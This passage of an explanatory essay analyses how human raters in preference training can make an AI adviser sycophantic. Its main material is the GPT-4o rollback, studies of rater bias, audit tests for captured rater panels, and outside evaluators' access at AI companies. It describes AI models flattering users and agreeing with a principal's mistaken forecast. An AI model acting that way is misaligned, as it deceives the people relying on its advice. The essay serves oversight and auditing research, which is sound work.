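OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT‑4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

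The episode fits the idea that users reward agreement, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI said the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping agreement in check. That weakening may have mattered as much as the new pressure towards agreement.

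Memory might have increased agreement without any change in the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question and measured how often the models agreed when they should not have. The profile raised that rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

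OpenAI's checks also missed the problem. The model generally did well on the standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Experts who tried the model themselves had not explicitly flagged it either. The company has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

GPT-4o differs from the minister's adviser because ChatGPT's users hold all sorts of opinions. Training on their approval teaches a model a general habit of agreeing with whoever is asking, and can't teach it one person's beliefs.

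### Whose opinions do reward models match?

If a reward model reflects the people who rated the answers, its scores might match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, turned the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared that distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

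The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also tended to match people with incomes under $30,000 better than members of certain religious groups or people with more extreme politics. The order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The rankings were most consistent for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less consistent for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Prompting the models to represent a particular group did not remove the bias.

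Elle also used PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 conversations between people and language models that records the participants' age, education, religion and other traits. On this dataset, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.930 against the opinions of all participants together, and the worst scored 0.732.

None of this reveals who rated the answers used to train those reward models. A model could match Southerners' opinions because Southerners rated its training data, because the text it first learned from contained similar views, or by coincidence. Few public collections of ratings describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses PRISM to train models on the ratings of a demographically representative panel.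 Without such detail, outsiders can hardly trace a model's opinion back to a group of raters.

Matching a group's opinions is also different from deferring to its members. A reward model could match the average Southerner's views on every survey question and still reward an adviser for telling a Southern governor that a forecast was wrong.

### How much do raters' backgrounds explain?

Studies of offensive language have linked ratings more directly to the people who gave them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) examined how raters' beliefs and identities affect their judgments of toxic posts. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) recounts that both are correlated with how toxic people find a message. Lai and colleagues reused 627 tweets from that research, each rated on a five-point scale by about five or six people. The raters were unanimous on only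 about 2% of the tweets.

Raters' beliefs matter more to the minister's case than their identities, because like-minded raters are those who share certain beliefs. If people's attitudes affect whether they find a tweet hateful, they could also affect whether they find a traffic warning alarmist. But evidence in the answer might reduce disagreement between raters about the toll road, since traffic is a matter of fact, while toxicity is largely a matter of judgment.

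Demographic categories often explain much less. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyzed 13,036 ratings by 262 people of how offensive online comments were. After adjustment for which comment was being rated, women's ratings differed from men's by only 0.02 points, well within chance. Differences between age groups were mostly under 0.2 points. Race made a larger difference, with Hispanic raters scoring comments about 0.6 points lower than Black raters. Overall agreement among the raters was poor, so much of their disagreement must have come from something other than gender or age.

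Knowing more about a rater helps to predict their marks. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographic information or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding both improved them by 22%. In an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, adding each rater's identity to the demographic information reduced the average error from 0.81 to 0.61. The same addition did not help in *When the Majority is Wrong*, where the error was 0.77 with demographics alone and 0.80 with identities as well. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that several studies found that demographics improved predictions, but did not check whether identifying each rater would have worked as well. In those studies, a category such as age may only have helped the model to recognise individuals.

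Personality may also matter. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that how people rated hate speech varied with their age and with traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. An office that hired raters because they were easy to work with might therefore change its panel's ratings without asking anyone about politics.

The strongest evidence that raters' judgments are stable across groups comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice that collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people. For each judgment, a rater chose between two actions in a dilemma, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. Raters from England, from the United States and from elsewhere each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Men chose it 43% of the time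 and women 41%. The largest age difference was between people under 35, at 47%, and people aged 45 to 54, at 41%.

These averages could hide disagreement about particular cases. If older raters chose the assertive action in one dilemma and younger raters chose it in another, both groups would have the same average while disagreeing on both dilemmas. The raters were also mostly American and British, and Taubenfeld and colleagues did not break the results down by party. Their findings are good evidence that age, gender and nationality don't greatly change people's general taste in advice, but weaker evidence about how people would judge advice on a disputed road that one party has promised to build.

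### Can age, nationality or party stand in for agreement?

A demographic category can stand in for agreement with a principal only if people in it hold the principal's mistaken belief much more often than other people do. Suppose, with the earlier assumptions unchanged, that 30% of all adults wrongly expect 40,000 vehicles a day, compared with 35% of the older half of the population and 60% of supporters of the minister's party.

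| Whom the office recruits | Share who hold the mistaken belief | Raters choose the agreeing answer | Adviser agrees after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults | 30% | 48% | 31% |
| Only older adults | 35% | 51% | 45% |
| Only party supporters | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| Only people who say they expect 40,000 | 100% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Recruiting by age pushes this panel over the threshold only because the representative sample was already close to it. Nationality would be even less useful to the minister, since most people who know the road live in the same country. Party affiliation could be a good proxy for views on a flagship project, but probably a poor one for views on a technical question on which the party has no known position, such as how quickly asphalt wears out. The surest method is to ask applicants what they think of the forecast, which amounts to the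 slanted entrance test described earlier.

The table also shows why a representative panel can still be deferential. If half of the public believed the minister's forecast, perhaps because the government had advertised it for years, a representative panel would do as much damage as a half-deferential one. Representative raters can also be just as likely as other raters to be loyal, or to depend on the minister's office for next month's work.

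Bhattacharjee and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that representative pools and samples designed for diversity may better capture people's dislike of unwarranted agreement. Their figures for Community Alignment give this some support. This is a good reason to recruit widely for questions of value. But for the toll road, a panel that matched the census on age, sex and region would still include very few people who had ever read a traffic count.

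## How can a captured rater pool be detected and prevented?

An auditor can detect a captured panel by asking independent people to rate the same mixed pairs without seeing what the panel chose. This test costs little, and a few dozen pairs are enough to expose heavy capture. Prevention is harder, because every safeguard has drawbacks and a principal who controls later training can bypass most of them. Nobody has published a trial of these tests or safeguards on raters who train an adviser for a principal. The evidence comes from theory, experiments on related problems, and the terms on which AI companies have recently given outside assessors access.

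### Agreement among raters proves little

Complete capture raises agreement among raters, which managers of rating projects often use to judge quality. With the earlier figures, two candid raters give the same verdict on a mixed pair 58% of the time, and two deferential raters 82% of the time. An office that replaced its whole panel with deferential raters could therefore report a marked improvement in quality.

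Partial capture can lower agreement instead. If sixteen of the forty raters are deferential, two raters picked at random agree only about half the time. An office might respond by dropping the raters who disagree most with their colleagues. This would tend to remove candid raters first, even though they are still the majority, because the deferential raters nearly always side with each other. A candid rater agrees with the other thirty-nine about 48% of the time, compared with 52% for a deferential rater.

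Testing the reward model can miss the problem too. Developers usually hold back some ratings from training and check whether the model predicts them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the held-back ratings come from the same affected raters, the check cannot reveal a bias those raters share. A reward model that had learned deference from the minister's panel would pass because it would predict the panel's marks well.

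A larger panel also helps less than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula for people who work in groups under shared conditions:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within the group)

With a correlation of 0.1, an average from 1,000 raters in groups of 200 is about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. The minister's forty raters, if they all work for one agency, are equivalent to about eight. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI answers. The formula describes only how precise an average is and doesn't account for any bias the raters share.

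### Rating the mixed pairs again

An auditor can check the panel by drawing mixed pairs at random from its recent work, removing the marks, and giving the pairs to a second group of raters that neither the minister's office nor its agency hired. These raters don't know how the panel voted or why they are being asked. If they choose the agreeing answer much less often than the panel did, something about the panel or its instructions favours agreement.

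The number of pairs depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. If p and q are the rates at which the two groups choose the agreeing answer, then

pairs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a panel at 54% and a candid group at 30%, the result is about 63 pairs. That is about a tenth of the roughly 620 needed earlier to tell a 54% preference from an even split, because the gap is 24 points instead of four.

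| Deferential raters out of 40 | Panel picks the agreeing answer | Pairs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | About 960 |
| 8 | 42% | About 250 |
| 16 | 54% | 63 |
| 20 | 60% | 40 |

63 pairs would cost about $315 at $15 an hour and twenty minutes a pair, which allows time to check the traffic counts. The test for eight deferential raters would cost only about $1,240.

These figures treat every mark as independent, but one person's marks tend to resemble each other, so the second group needs enough people as well as enough pairs. If the correlation between one person's marks is 0.1, then by the same survey formula five people can never supply more evidence than 50 independent marks would, however many pairs they rate. Twenty people would need to rate about 83 pairs in total to match 63 independent marks.

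The auditor also has to decide which instructions to give the second group. If the office's guidelines are captured, anyone who applies them faithfully will reproduce the panel's marks. The auditor can give half of the group the office's guidelines and ask the other half only which answer the evidence supports. If only the second half departs from the panel, the guidelines are the likely cause. If both halves do, the auditor should look at who is on the panel.

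An office could still spoil the test by choosing the pairs itself, so the auditor needs the full record of prompts and answers. If the adviser is now so deferential that it writes few corrections, the auditor also needs someone to write the missing ones.

The test also measures only the difference between the two groups, which doesn't show whether either is wrong. Independent raters might share the minister's mistake or know too little to spot it. Including some questions about roads that have already opened would help, because the auditor could then check both groups against the actual traffic.

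### Telling loyal, dependent and like-minded raters apart

Once an auditor has found a tilt, the remedy depends on its cause. Three changes to the task should distinguish the kinds of rater. These predictions are inferences from how each kind works, and no one has tested them on a real panel.

An auditor could change the forecast that the prompt attributes to the minister from 40,000 vehicles a day to 25,000. Only like-minded raters should stay with the old figure, as when the minister really changes course. The auditor could also promise anonymity, which should let dependent raters report what they think but not affect the others. Finally, the auditor could remove the minister's name and forecast from the prompt. Loyal and dependent raters would then have nothing to defer to, while like-minded raters would still choose 40,000.

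The table applies this to a panel with 24 candid raters and 16 deferential ones who are all of the same kind. It assumes that loyal and dependent raters judge like candid ones when they have no reason to defer.

| Version of the task | Panel picks 40,000 if the 16 are loyal | If they are dependent | If they are like-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Minister said to expect 25,000 | 22% | 22% | 54% |
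| Marks are anonymous | 54% | 30% | 54% |
| Minister's name and view removed | 30% | 30% | 54% |

The first and second changes together separate all three, but no single change does. Detecting the fall from 54% to 30% again takes about 63 pairs for each version. If half of the sixteen were loyal and half dependent, anonymity would lower the rate only to 42%, and the auditor would need about 270 pairs for each version.

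An audit may not work as planned with real raters. They may already know the minister's forecast from the news, so a prompt that changed it would look like a mistake. Raters who have always submitted marks under a personal identifier also have little reason to believe a promise of anonymity. The promise would be more credible if the auditor collected the marks on a separate system and never asked for names, but the auditor could then no longer compare the same person's marks across versions.

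Repeating questions is a weaker test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items in later sessions, rewording them, and randomising the order of the answers to find ratings that don't reflect a real preference. These checks catch careless raters, but a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or "helpful to the minister", will pass them. For this problem, they recommend other tools, including investigating how raters interpret the question.

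Another way to detect capture is to look for sudden shifts in the marks around events such as a change in the guidelines or in a vendor's policy, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. If the panel's preference for agreement jumped every time contracts came up for renewal, the raters' dependence on renewal would be the obvious explanation. The pattern would not prove it, though, because the prompts or the adviser might have changed at the same time.

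### What can outsiders see?

All of these tests need access that outsiders rarely have. In the review of six model families, Chalkidis graded the public documents on ten questions, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete). Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing about hiring raters. Among the six, only OpenAI's InstructGPT project shared its complete guidelines, and only Anthropic's 2022 project published its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons.

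The survey covers documents up to August 2025. Secrecy may explain why later documents disclose less, but Chalkidis also suggests that companies have shifted their focus to reasoning and other new abilities, have little new to say about human feedback, and rely more on feedback from AI systems.

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish each rater's marks instead of a single combined verdict. An outsider could then see whether 54% of the panel or 95% of it had chosen the agreeing answer. But this would also expose the raters, because the minister's office could see who keeps choosing answers like B. It would be safer to give the auditor the marks with raters' names and publish only the totals.

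An auditor can test the adviser without access to the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a protocol that looks for signs that stressed raters have taught a publicly available model to be too emotionally validating. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories, and collects at least five answers to each prompt. They have planned a pilot but not yet reported results. The design would also suit the minister's adviser. The categories could be the minister's mistakes about favourite projects, the minister's mistakes about other subjects, cases where the minister is right, and questions on which the minister has no known view.

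Running that test before and after each round of training would catch an adviser that had stopped correcting the minister on flagship projects but nowhere else. The test could not show that the raters caused the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their own protocol has the same limit, because a model's behaviour also depends on its earlier training and standing instructions.

### Taking appointment and pay away from the principal

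The most obvious safeguard is to have another body, such as a national audit office, hire and pay the raters. The best evidence for it is the Gujarat experiment, where a package of changes that included outside assignment of auditors and central payment cut false passes by about 80%. The audit office would have to learn what the raters need to know and arrange security clearances, and it would probably be slower than the ministry's usual agency.

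The minister could get round this safeguard by influencing the audit office. If the ministry sets the panel's budget or can veto raters on security grounds, it keeps much of its old power. Anthropic's conditions for the outside evaluators of its models provide a useful standard. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. A rating agency that earned a third of its revenue from the ministry would not meet that standard, even if the audit office had signed the contract.

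Random selection from a list of qualified people would stop an office from picking favourites. If a fifth of a long list is deferential, a panel of forty drawn at random reaches the threshold of fourteen deferential raters only about 2% of the time. Smaller panels are riskier: a panel of ten has about a 12% chance of including the four or more deferential raters needed to reach its threshold. A random draw also passes over some excellent raters for merely qualified ones.

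But a random draw only reflects who is on the list, so a principal who decides who belongs on it can shape the panel without controlling the draw. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, which starts by defining the population it is meant to represent. For questions of value, that population might be all adult citizens. For the toll road, it might be everyone with experience of traffic forecasting, including those who work for the road's critics.

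Fixed terms protect raters who need the money. In the earlier example, choosing the expected answer was worth $2.12 a pair to an insecure contractor, nearly all of it from the lower risk of losing the job. If nobody could end the contract early, only the $1 bonus would be at stake, and the gain would fall to three cents. Because the contractor valued an honest mark at 50 cents, they would then choose B.

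A rater's fixed term has to guarantee paid hours, or the vendor could withhold tasks. It should also not be renewable, or raters would again fear losing their jobs as the end approached. This means keeping some poor raters until their terms expire and losing good ones who have just learned the work. An office could still hint that cooperative raters will get jobs in the ministry afterwards.

### Guidelines and outcomes

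Someone outside the minister's office could also write the guidelines. The outsider may know little about what the office needs, and might reward ten-page memos nobody has time to read. Coyne's idea of rating each quality separately allows a compromise: the office could write the rules on length and tone, and the outsider could write the rules on evidence and warnings.

Even if someone independent of the minister's office writes the guidelines, the office could regain influence by answering raters' questions about hard cases or supplying the worked examples. It could also use its own rules to penalise a "negative" tone. Publishing every version of the guidelines, the examples and the answers to raters' questions would make this influence easier to spot. A ministry could fairly object to publishing examples based on confidential advice, but it could use invented examples instead.

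A different approach is to score the advice against what happens, so that the score doesn't depend on the minister's opinion or the raters' loyalties. Suppose one answer gives a 90% chance that the road will carry at least 35,000 vehicles a day and another gives 20%. If the road carries 25,000, the squared error, a common scoring rule in which lower is better, is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.04 for the second.

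The drawback is that the road may take six years to build, which is too long for an adviser retrained every quarter. If the adviser persuades the minister to cancel the road, nobody will ever count its traffic. The office could instead score forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as next quarter's rail passengers or the price of the winning bid on a contract. That would reward accuracy in general, but it might miss an adviser that was accurate about rail passengers and deferential about the toll road. A principal could also choose which forecasts to score, or ask questions so vague that no outcome could prove the answer wrong.

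Economists have designed payments that encourage honest reports when no outcome is available yet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions one called Bayesian truth serum. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of the panel chooses B, but raters on average expected only 20% to do so. Part of the payment for choosing B then depends on ln(0.4 / 0.2), or +0.69. For A, chosen by 60% when raters expected 80%, that part depends on ln(0.6 / 0.8), or −0.29.

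This would help a panel of dependent raters who privately doubt the forecast, because each would gain by admitting their doubt if the others were honest too. It would not change the marks of like-minded raters, and like the integrity contracts described earlier, it works only if the principal wants honest reports. The survey notes that a platform's contracting process may select the labelers, a problem that no payment to those already selected can solve.

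### Can a better way of counting protect the panel?

Loyal raters can exaggerate their preferences as well as choose the minister's side. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. One of their examples can be adapted to the toll road. Suppose one rater cares only about support for the road and another only about accuracy. A balanced answer scores ½ on each quality, and a cheerleading answer scores ¾ on support and 0 on accuracy. If training adds up the raters' reported preferences, the balanced answer wins by 1 to ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as the second values it, their reported preferences on accuracy cancel out, and the cheerleading answer wins by ¾ to ½.

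Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They therefore look for a strategyproof method, one in which a rater never does better by lying, whatever the others do. In the worst case, though, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is one-fortieth for the minister's panel. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

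Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median across raters for each quality. To allow for uncertainty, it then picks the adviser that does best under the least favourable plausible estimate. Under some extra assumptions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as that rater marks more pairs. This is a theoretical result, with no experiment on human raters.

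In the two-answer example, candid raters have a log-odds of −0.85 for the agreeing answer and deferential raters +2.20. A simple median would stay at −0.85 as long as fewer than twenty of the forty raters were deferential, and the adviser would agree with the minister's mistakes 1% of the time, as it would with a wholly candid panel. Once twenty-one were deferential, the median would jump to +2.20 and the adviser would agree almost always. The median therefore raises the number of deferential raters needed from fourteen to twenty-one, but a principal who chooses all forty could easily find seven more.

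Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences should count. Their method stops members of such a panel from gaining by exaggeration, but it doesn't correct an unrepresentative panel. Like-minded raters report their real preferences, and so do loyal raters who sincerely prefer an adviser that supports the minister.

Exaggeration also matters less if raters can change only which answer they choose, not how strongly they lean towards it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that in this limiting case, ordinary training from ratings approaches a strategyproof vote on separate issues. A packed panel would still win that vote by reporting its true preferences.

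### Subtracting the bias

If an auditor knows what the bias is, the developer can try to remove it during training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. They add a number for each annotator that represents how much the person favours some declared attribute. When only answer A has the attribute, the model becomes

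log-odds of preferring A = quality of A − quality of B + the annotator's bias

Ferrara and colleagues tested this by adding signatures to answers and giving sixty simulated annotators a preference for names that signalled a gender or a race. Ordinary DPO raised the share of one favoured group of names from about half to 96%. The adjusted method removed 81% to 95% of such shifts, with no loss in quality according to an AI judge. With real annotators who preferred longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length DPO had added. A method for handling disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the favoured names, because a bias that every group shares causes no disagreement.

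For the minister's panel, the declared attribute would be agreement with the minister. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the marks can reveal how biased each annotator is compared with the others, but not how biased they are as a group. If all forty raters prefer agreement to the same degree, their marks fit equally well with agreement being a real virtue. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the shared preference counts as quality. By default, the method keeps agreement as common as it was before training.

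That default would be a mistake if all the pairs were mixed, because the method would also treat a candid panel's dislike of agreement as bias. The adviser would then go on agreeing with mistakes 40% of the time whatever the raters did. The method works better if half of the pairs concern questions on which the minister is right. Suppose that on these pairs too, candid raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time and deferential raters choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time. With sixteen deferential raters, the panel favours agreement by an average log-odds of 0.71 across both kinds of pair. Subtracting this leaves −0.55 on the mixed pairs, which at a β of 5 is enough to cut agreement with mistakes from 40% to 4%. Without the subtraction, agreement with mistakes would rise to 60%.

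Subtracting the bias doesn't help, however, with forty deferential raters. They prefer agreement equally strongly whether the minister is right or wrong, so their marks contain no information about the traffic, and the adviser stays at 40%. Bias adjustment needs a mixed panel, with some candid raters whose judgment it can recover.

A principal could also misuse the declaration. The minister's office might declare that a preference for answers predicting financial losses is a bias and have the developer subtract it, or set a high target for how often the adviser should agree. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of attributes normative and say it should involve the people affected. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. The independent group that rated the mixed pairs again could supply these judgments, if the auditor had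 good reason to trust the group.

In the simulation, the method's estimates for individual annotators closely matched the planted biases, with a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using such estimates to flag biased annotators while rating is still under way, and they recommend treating the estimates as personal data. The minister's office could use them to identify candid raters, which is a good reason to keep the estimates with the auditor.

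### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have given outsiders some of the access that an auditor of raters would need. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

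The terms address several ways a company could control a review. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. So far only METR has these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

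On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's description of its terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

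Critics found these terms too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Access to Slack would also matter in an audit of raters, because an instruction to drop inconvenient raters is more likely to appear in a chat message than in a contract.

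The assessors review models and safeguards. They don't rate answers for training, and their presence doesn't make a rater pool independent. Apollo's work comes closest, since it includes checking that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to training data, source code and discussions with researchers where an evaluation needs them, but none of the assignments it lists covers how OpenAI chooses or pays its raters. Still, an assessor with METR's terms at Anthropic could in principle run the re-rating test and publish the result even if the company objected. The minister's office has no such assessor and would have to invite one.

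### Who can stop the principal from starting again?

The hardest objection is that whoever controls later training can undo any panel's work. Suppose a wholly candid panel has reduced the adviser's rate of agreement with the minister's mistakes to 1%. One more round at a β of 5, with forty deferential raters, would raise that rate to 99.8%. The office could do this without dismissing or pressuring anyone on the candid panel. It could even publish the panel's guidelines, then order a supplementary round from other raters. It could also leave training alone and rewrite the adviser's standing instructions.

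The safeguards therefore need a principal who wants to be bound by them. Some do, because an adviser's agreement is worth more when the adviser is known to be independent. A bank asked to lend money for the toll road will ignore an endorsement from an adviser whose raters the minister chose, but it may give some weight to an endorsement from an adviser the minister could not influence. An honest minister might also want to be bound for fear that two years of defending the road in public would distort their judgment.

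Such a minister has to accept the limits before seeing the adviser's verdict on the road, because anyone can promise to respect a verdict they already know is favourable. The contract with the supplier could require an outside auditor to test any retrained version, or any version with changed standing instructions, on mixed pairs before the ministry uses it. But the supplier would have to refuse if the ministry asked for an exception, and it may not do so if it depends on the ministry for its income.

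If the principal doesn't want to be bound, someone else must have the power to bind it. A parliament could require the test by law, give an audit office access to every round of training, and forbid the ministry from using any version that fails it. Without such a power, the principal sets the terms. For example, OpenAI said its assessments support commitments it had made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it still negotiated the scope of each assessment, and the result was narrower than Altman's promise two months earlier.

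An outside body can be captured too, especially if the government appoints its head and sets its budget. A parliament could give the opposition a say in the appointment and fix the budget for several years, as it might for any other watchdog. These safeguards would make it harder for the minister to train a deferential adviser in secret, but the minister could still choose not to consult a candid one.
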